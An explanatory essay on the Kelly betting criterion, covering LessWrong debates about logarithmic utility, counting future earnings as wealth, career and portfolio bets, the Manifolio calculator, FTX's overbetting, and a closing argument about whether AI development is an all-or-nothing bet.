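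*Why bet Kelly?*, a second LessWrong post with almost the same title as Zimmerman's, gives a general reason to expect something close to Kelly when utility is bounded. The Kelly bettor's average lead in log wealth over another strategy grows in proportion to the number of bets, n, while the random swings in that lead grow only in proportion to √n, so the other strategy finishes ahead less and less often. If utility is bounded, those cases can't be good enough to make up for their rarity. A commenter objected that the appeal of betting everything lies in the rare cases, so dismissing them assumes the conclusion. That objection is fair if utility is linear and unlimited, but it doesn't apply when utility is bounded.

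Utility has to be bounded both above and below. With γ = 2 it is bounded only above, and the bettor will stake 10% of the bankroll on the 60% coin forever. In 1971, Samuelson considered utility bounded in both directions and found that no fixed fraction is the best strategy, although the Kelly fraction may be the best of the fixed ones. The ideal strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly when the bettor is poor and less when the bettor is rich. That fits Mowshowitz's advice that someone betting for profit should stake the last of a dwindling bankroll all at once.

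### SimonM and Demski on repeated bets

In 2021 SimonM wrote a post titled "Kelly isn't about logarithmic utility" and opened it by saying three times that Kelly is about repeated bets. After objections, SimonM added a word to make the title *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*. The post accepts that Kelly maximises expected log wealth, but holds that people learn more by thinking about compounding. It lists four properties that hold whatever the bettor's utility:

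- Kelly gives the fastest long-run growth.
- It reaches a distant target sooner than other strategies.
- The expected ratio of any other strategy's wealth to Kelly's is at most one.
- No other strategy beats it more than half the time.

The last item holds only over many bets. On a single flip of the 60% coin, someone who stakes 21% finishes ahead of a Kelly bettor 60% of the time.

Abram Demski replied on 1 March 2021 with "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility", arguing that nearly every case for Kelly brings in logarithmic utility somewhere. He objected in particular to planning for the typical outcome. Suppose a player starts with $100 and bets half their money on each of 100 flips of a fair coin that returns three times the stake on heads. Each head doubles the player's money and each tail halves it, so 50 heads leave the player with the original $100. But 51 heads leave $400 and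 49 leave $25, for an average of $212.50. Both results are nearly as likely as an even split, so he saw no reason to plan only for the even split. He argued that aiming for the best median is no better as a general principle, since it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

Demski was equally unconvinced by Ole Peters, a physicist whose "ergodicity economics" replaces averages over possible outcomes with averages over time. Wealth that keeps growing has no time average, so Peters averages the growth rate instead. Demski thought that choosing to look at ratios just meant taking the logarithm without defending it.

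Demski had expected one argument to hold, namely that a long series of bets pushes most risk-averse people towards logarithmic behaviour. He gave it up after reading SimonM's own source, the economist Jan Mossin. Mossin had shown that people whose utility is a power of their wealth, such as its square root, can treat each bet as if it were their last, so the number of bets remaining doesn't affect how much they stake. Mossin's result doesn't conflict with Zimmerman's, because a capped goal isn't a power function.

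He made one exception, for people who want to be richer than everyone else. They have a reason to bet Kelly whatever their utility function. He still thought Kelly was a decent rule of thumb, mainly because research on income and well-being suggests that utility is roughly logarithmic.

SimonM and Demski mostly agreed by the end. SimonM had meant to help people who don't know their own utility function and want bets they can repeat without risking ruin, not to prove that Kelly is right. Demski wrote that on reflection he entirely agreed. Looking at how different strategies behave is a sensible way for people to find out what they want, but someone who looks at the 38% row of the table and likes it hasn't made a mistake.

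### Counting future earnings as wealth

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a LessWrong post of March 2026, starts from logarithmic utility and discusses what should count as wealth. In its example, a rich eccentric flips two fair coins and pays even money on any stake unless both land heads. The player has a 75% chance of winning, so full Kelly means staking half of everything they own. The author called the assumptions behind this stake "wildly conservative" because a player who goes broke still has family, public services and years of salary to come, but wrote that most people would call the stake insanely aggressive. Counting future earnings worth 20% of current wealth raises the stake from 50% to 60% of current wealth. If future earnings exceed current wealth, the player should bet all their current wealth.

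Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, had worked out the general case to show that some of the big bettors in the coin experiment might have been rational. Suppose a player has g in the game and w outside it. For a single even-odds bet, the best stake as a fraction of g is

(2p − 1)(1 + w/g)

up to a maximum of 1. This is just the Kelly fraction of total wealth, paid out of the part that the player can actually bet. One commenter on the 2026 post said much the same, and preferred adding future income to the bankroll to calling utility less curved than a logarithm. The author was happy with either description.

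Counting future earnings as wealth can greatly change how much a gamble is worth. Mowshowitz compared being left with $10,000 for certain to a coin flip between being left with $100 and $1 million. Under logarithmic utility, the two are equally good. But for someone who also counts $500,000 of future earnings, the coin flip is as good as about $366,000 for certain.

A player with more bets to come has reason to bet less, even with a large income outside the game. Under Viswanathan's formula for a single bet, a player with outside wealth of 1,000 times the game money would stake all of the game money on the 60% coin. With 25 flips to play, the best first bet is about 66% of it, because a player who goes broke can't bet on the later flips. A reply to the 2026 post made this objection in general terms, accepting the all-in bet as a one-off but not as a policy.

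One reader asked how the author would answer Mowshowitz and SimonM, who think even the Kelly bet is reckless. Another quoted Mowshowitz's remark that Kelly is "far too aggressive" for a small bankroll, but he was talking about betting to gain data and experience, not to win money at known odds. His 25% to 50% range doesn't settle the matter either, since it leaves out people who can top up the bankroll from a salary.

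The author conceded the point about unknown edges. Most people who bet against skilled opponents in a busy market misjudge their edge, and many have a negative one. Outside wealth multiplies the edge in Viswanathan's formula, so it also multiplies any error in estimating it. Someone whose future earnings equal their savings, and who believes a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, would stake 40% of those savings. The right stake is 20% if the true chance is 55%, and zero if the coin is fair.

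## Using the rule for careers, portfolios and other decisions outside gambling

Zvi Mowshowitz's sequel to the Kelly post is about people whose situations break the formula's assumptions. He thought they should ignore the formula and bet far more. Most of his examples come from outside gambling, or from parts of a gambler's life that the formula leaves out.

### When to bet far above Kelly

A deadline is the clearest case for betting more than the Kelly rule recommends. In the film *Rounders*, a poker player owes the Russian mob $15,000 by the next day and can raise only $10,000, so he takes it to a card game. If he could instead bet on three flips of the 60% coin, staking the Kelly amount of 20% of his money each time would require him to win all three, a 22% chance. If he staked $5,000 each time until he had $15,000 or nothing, his chance would be 74%.

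He could be right to gamble even without an edge. Mowshowitz told a story about the founder of UPS, who couldn't make payroll, flew to Las Vegas, bet everything on black and won. A reader pointed out that this was apparently Fred Smith of FedEx, who turned $5,000 into $27,000 and paid the company's fuel bill. Casino games normally favour the house, so the Kelly stake is nothing, but a company that will close without the cash has little to lose by trying. (Nobody tells stories about the founders who tried this and lost, so it's no evidence of how often it works.)

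Tournaments with a few large prizes reward risk in the same way. A Magic player who wins half the rounds gets nothing, the same as one who loses them all, so Mowshowitz thought players were wrong to pick safe decks over risky ones.

Other bettors have no deadline but need a regular income from their bets. Mowshowitz used to read forum posts by hard-working sports bettors with mid-five-figure bankrolls, who staked a careful 1–3% on each game and paid the rent out of their winnings. Suppose one of them has $50,000, an edge of 5% at even odds, and living costs of $3,000 a month. Full Kelly is 5%, so a 2% stake is well inside Mowshowitz's range. But it earns only $50 per bet on average, so covering living costs takes 60 bets a month. If a bad run cuts the bankroll to $40,000, the same 60 bets earn an average of $2,400. The bettor has to take the other $600 from the bankroll, which makes the next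 month's bets smaller still.

Mowshowitz's own overbetting with a fixed sum was a way to avoid this, and it was less reckless than it sounds. Someone who puts $5,000 of a $100,000 fortune into a betting account and then stakes 40% of the account is risking 2% of what they own. When he lost the whole account on his second attempt, he never learned whether he'd had an edge, but he thought the result was "very good" because it let him move on. At MetaMed, his medical research company, he ignored the start-up advice to fail fast, and he called this an expensive mistake. Limiting how much money one can lose doesn't limit the loss of time and goodwill, or the worry.

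Most people also have a great deal that they can't stake, such as their friends, their health and their ability to work. Losing a third of their cash may therefore be a small loss overall. Mowshowitz still thought cash mattered, because people who run out have to borrow, which takes time and favours as well as interest. But in some families, relatives expect anyone with savings to spend them. People in that position would lose the money anyway, so they risk little by making a risky bet, and a big win might get them out of poverty.

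Mowshowitz's argument is weakest on retirement. He complained that people treat all saving as retirement saving, and that older people buy bonds for a "safety" that protects them against a fall in the stock market but not against bigger risks. A commenter replied that he had said a lot about what people do wrong and very little about what they should do instead, and that if he meant they should keep holding stocks into old age, he hadn't justified it. Mowshowitz answered that he couldn't safely give investment advice, for legal reasons, and that what to do was a separate and complicated topic. The commenter had a point, because retired people can't top up their savings from a salary, and Mowshowitz had recommended betting a quarter to a half of Kelly when a bankroll can't be topped up.

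### Jobs, friends and reputation as bankrolls

Jacob Falkovich (2020), in *Kelly Bet on Everything*, used the criterion to argue that his friends were too timid. They had savings and talent but stayed in jobs they hated, and didn't flirt, travel or say what they thought. Falkovich thought most good things have logarithmic value. A new friend is worth perhaps a tenth as much to someone with ten friends as to someone with one, and doubling a blog's readership is about equally hard, and equally valuable, at any size. He concluded that people should bet Kelly on most things, once they have worked out their bankroll and edge.

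Mowshowitz offered a neat test for whether someone has logarithmic utility for money. They do if, starting with $1,000, they would risk at most $750 for an equal chance of winning $3,000, because the bet either quarters or quadruples their money. His other examples are looser. The best is his time as a stand-up comedian in New York, where shows gave him stage time only if he brought three or four paying guests. Being funny was his edge, and friends willing to come were his bankroll. The comparison works because each show left him with fewer willing friends, and he had nearly run out by the time he was good enough to perform without bringing anyone. His successful request for a 50% raise was a different sort of bet. He had already quit and been offered 30% to come back, so he probably wasn't risking much.

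In LessWrong's later review of the best posts of 2020, Raemon found the mathematics "pretty fuzzy" and thought Falkovich could have used the same examples to tell people to be less risk averse, without mentioning Kelly. Raemon still liked the attempt to connect everyday advice to a general theory, but wanted a version that worked through a couple of the examples properly.

Another reviewer found an error. Falkovich told readers to stake a percentage of their bankroll equal to their edge, which is right only at even odds. If a market puts an event at 25% and the bettor believes 50%, the odds are 3 to 1 and the edge is 100%, so his rule would have the bettor stake everything. The Kelly stake is a third, and anything over two thirds shrinks the typical bankroll. Falkovich replied that his "edge" included both the payout and the probabilities, and he added a link to the full formula. But the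 edge in this example already includes the payout. His rule would need to divide the edge by the odds or use Mowshowitz's wording, in which the bettor tries to win, rather than stake, a percentage of the bankroll equal to the edge.

The bets Mowshowitz recommends are rarely at even odds. Starting a business or flirting with someone out of one's league usually brings a small loss and occasionally a large gain. Following his rule leads to the most overbetting on bets of this kind.

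### A career choice in numbers

Suppose someone has saved $60,000 and is considering a year-long venture that would cost $30,000, including lost pay. It has a 30% chance of bringing in $200,000 and otherwise brings in nothing, so the expected profit is $30,000. With logarithmic utility, the venture's value depends on what they count as wealth.

| Wealth counted | Without the venture | If it fails | If it succeeds | Certain amount that is equally good |
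|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings only | $60,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 | $55,300 |
| Savings and $400,000 of future earnings | $460,000 | $430,000 | $630,000 | $482,200 |

The last column comes from averaging the logarithms of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the top row that is 0.3 × ln 230,000 + 0.7 × ln 30,000, which equals the logarithm of about 55,300. If they count only their savings, the venture is as bad as losing $4,700, so they should turn it down. Once they also count future earnings, for the reasons given in the debate over logarithmic utility, it is as good as a gift of $22,200.

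The net odds are 17 to 3, so the Kelly stake is 17.6% of wealth, or about $10,600 of the savings. But the venture requires the full $30,000, and staking that much is better than staking nothing only for someone with more than about $76,000 in total. Counting $16,000 of future earnings as wealth would change the answer, and almost everyone young enough to be considering this will earn more than that.

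That makes the case for Falkovich's advice look strong, but the case depends on figures that people choosing a career don't have. The 30% is a guess. On savings alone, the venture becomes worthwhile at 34%, and nobody can tell 30% from 34% for a business that doesn't exist yet. Including future earnings lowers the threshold to 18%, which leaves more room for error. The $400,000 is also a guess, and the calculation assumes that failure doesn't change it. If failure reduced later earnings by more than about 7%, turning the venture down would again be better. Failure could also raise later earnings, through skills and contacts. Successful ventures also rarely pay one fixed sum.

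Past results can narrow the guesses a little. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* reports that when Carl Shulman compared founding a start-up with staying in a software job in 2012, the two came out about equal for someone with typical risk aversion and typical chances of success. That suggests the decision mostly depends on how unusual the founder is, which founders are poorly placed to judge.

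Few people can take a year off for a venture more than a handful of times, so the argument that Kelly wins in the long run is weak here. Someone who uses expected log wealth to choose a career is therefore assuming that money has logarithmic value to them.

### Several bets at once

The simple formula assumes that the rest of the bankroll is safe while a bet is running, which isn't true for an investor with a dozen stocks or anyone with several bets open at once. In a comment quoted in *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, the LessWrong user johnswentworth wrote that the form of Kelly most worth remembering is "maximize expected log wealth", because it also covers a whole portfolio.

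Suppose a bettor can bet on five separate 60% coins, all flipped together. Applying the formula to each coin separately would mean staking 20% five times, which is the entire bankroll. About one time in a hundred, all five bets would lose and the bettor would have nothing left. With a sixth coin, the formula would call for 120% of the bankroll. To size the bets jointly, the bettor lists every combination of results, calculates the logarithm of final wealth for each, and picks the stakes that give the highest average. For five coins, that is about 16.5% on each.

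The reduction is much larger if the bets depend on each other. If all five are bets on the same coin flip, the right total is 20% of the bankroll, or 4% each. A bettor who applied the formula to each bet separately would stake the whole bankroll on that flip.

Manifolio, a calculator for the prediction market site Manifold, does part of this automatically. Manifold users bet play money on questions, and each purchase moves the odds against the buyer, so the fixed-odds formula tends to give too large a bet. The user enters a question and their own probability, and Manifolio finds the bet size that maximises expected log wealth after all their bets have resolved, accounting for the shift in price and simulating how their other open bets might turn out. The result is close to the Kelly fraction of everything they hold on the site if they have many small bets, and closer to the Kelly fraction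 of their spare cash if they have one enormous bet.

Will Howard, who built the program, listed two simplifications. It assumes the market's probability is correct for every other bet, so its recommended bets are too small for a user with a real edge. It also treats bets as independent, which makes its recommendations too large for a user who has bet on one candidate in ten questions. Because it sizes one new bet at a time, it can't recommend reducing an existing one. One commenter wanted it to count future income as well, since Manifold users can earn or buy more play money.

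Howard also argued that Kelly betting is good for the market itself, and a little algebra shows why. If the market's probability is m and a full Kelly bettor believes p, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Someone who believed 60% when the market was at 50% ends up with either 1.2 or 0.8 times their money. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, changes the weight on a hypothesis by the same ratios. So if everyone bets full Kelly on one question at a time, the price is an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, and wealth moves towards the people whose probabilities have been best. Half Kelly may suit the bettor better, but the market price then improves more slowly.

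### Charity and civilisation

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, justified betting more than the Kelly criterion recommends by saying he wanted to make money to give it away. A rich person soon runs out of things to buy, but in an April 2022 interview that Constantin quotes, Bankman-Fried argued that the world's problems can absorb billions of dollars a year, so donors should care about the expected amount they give and hardly at all about the risk. He completely agreed when the interviewer suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

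In 2020 he had given an example on Twitter of a single bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Full Kelly for someone with $100,000 is about $10,000, and he said he would probably stake $50,000. This is a milder departure than it looks, because if the bet were repeated at five times Kelly, the typical bankroll would still grow at about 38% of the best rate. The rule that twice Kelly means no growth fails badly at odds this long. On an ordinary bet, such as the 60% coin, five times Kelly would mean staking everything.

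Constantin's main objection was that large donations do have diminishing returns. A second $1,000 may buy as many mosquito nets as the first, but a charity's hundredth employee is less useful than its first, and nobody can choose the last grants in a billion-dollar budget as carefully as the first. FTX's foundation mostly funded small new organisations, where returns diminish sharply. The objection applies much less to ordinary donors. A $5,000 gift to a cause that receives $100 million is 0.005% of the cause's money, well below the 2% Kelly stake on a coin that wins 51% of the time. The donor can reasonably bet the whole gift, unless thousands of others are betting on the same coin flip.

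She also argued that Kelly betting is best for anyone who wants to maximise long-run wealth and doesn't care about extremely unlikely outcomes. Her conclusion depends mostly on that condition. She was wrong to add that Kelly gives the best result at any percentile, which is true only as the number of bets grows without limit. In 100 flips of the 60% coin, a bettor near the 99th percentile wins 71 times and ends with about 650 times the starting bankroll at full Kelly, but 8,700 times at double Kelly. Near the 1st percentile, with 49 wins, full Kelly leaves 9% of the bankroll and half Kelly leaves 50%.

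Her objection to going all-in forever is much stronger. The economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. He was willing to, with some caveats about whether the second Earth was really a separate one. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any remain is only one in 840.

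FTX collapsed in November 2022, after sending about $10 billion of its customers' money to Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Mowshowitz, who had once worked at the same trading company as Bankman-Fried, wrote in *Sadly, FTX* (2022) that the collapse was an ordinary risk rather than a freak event. He saw it less as a failure of risk management than as "a philosophical decision" to do without the usual kind, and admitted that he hadn't put the clues together himself. He thought the approach was bad even for someone who valued every dollar equally. A trading firm needs ready cash to take its next opportunity, but Alameda borrowed money that lenders could recall and put it into investments it couldn't sell quickly. It was also making one bet many times over, because its coins, investments and ability to borrow all depended on cryptocurrency prices.

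These views on risk probably helped to bankrupt the firm. They explain the fraud less well, since plenty of traders overbet and go broke without using their customers' deposits. Constantin also thought Bankman-Fried had confused wild gambles with ordinary ambition. Bankman-Fried's examples of risk-neutral thinking included founding FTX when he gave it a 20% chance of success, but a cautious person with some savings might do that too, because they would have lost little if it failed.

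In a 2023 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander applied the rule to artificial intelligence. He agreed that technology has been a great bet overall and that people had done harm by blocking things like nuclear power. But he argued that most technologies fail in limited ways, so humanity can take the loss and bet again, whereas developing one that could destroy the world means staking everything. Some readers answered that refusing a technology forever is also an all-or-nothing choice. Others answered that AI research is thousands of small projects, which people can expand or cut back as results come in, though this works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. Several thought he had greatly overestimated the danger. Logarithmic utility also treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so any chance of extinction, however small, outweighs every possible benefit. That would rule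 out AI, but it would equally rule out a world without AI that had some chance of dying in a nuclear war or a pandemic. The rule can't rank two options that both carry some risk of extinction, so anyone choosing between them has to estimate each risk.
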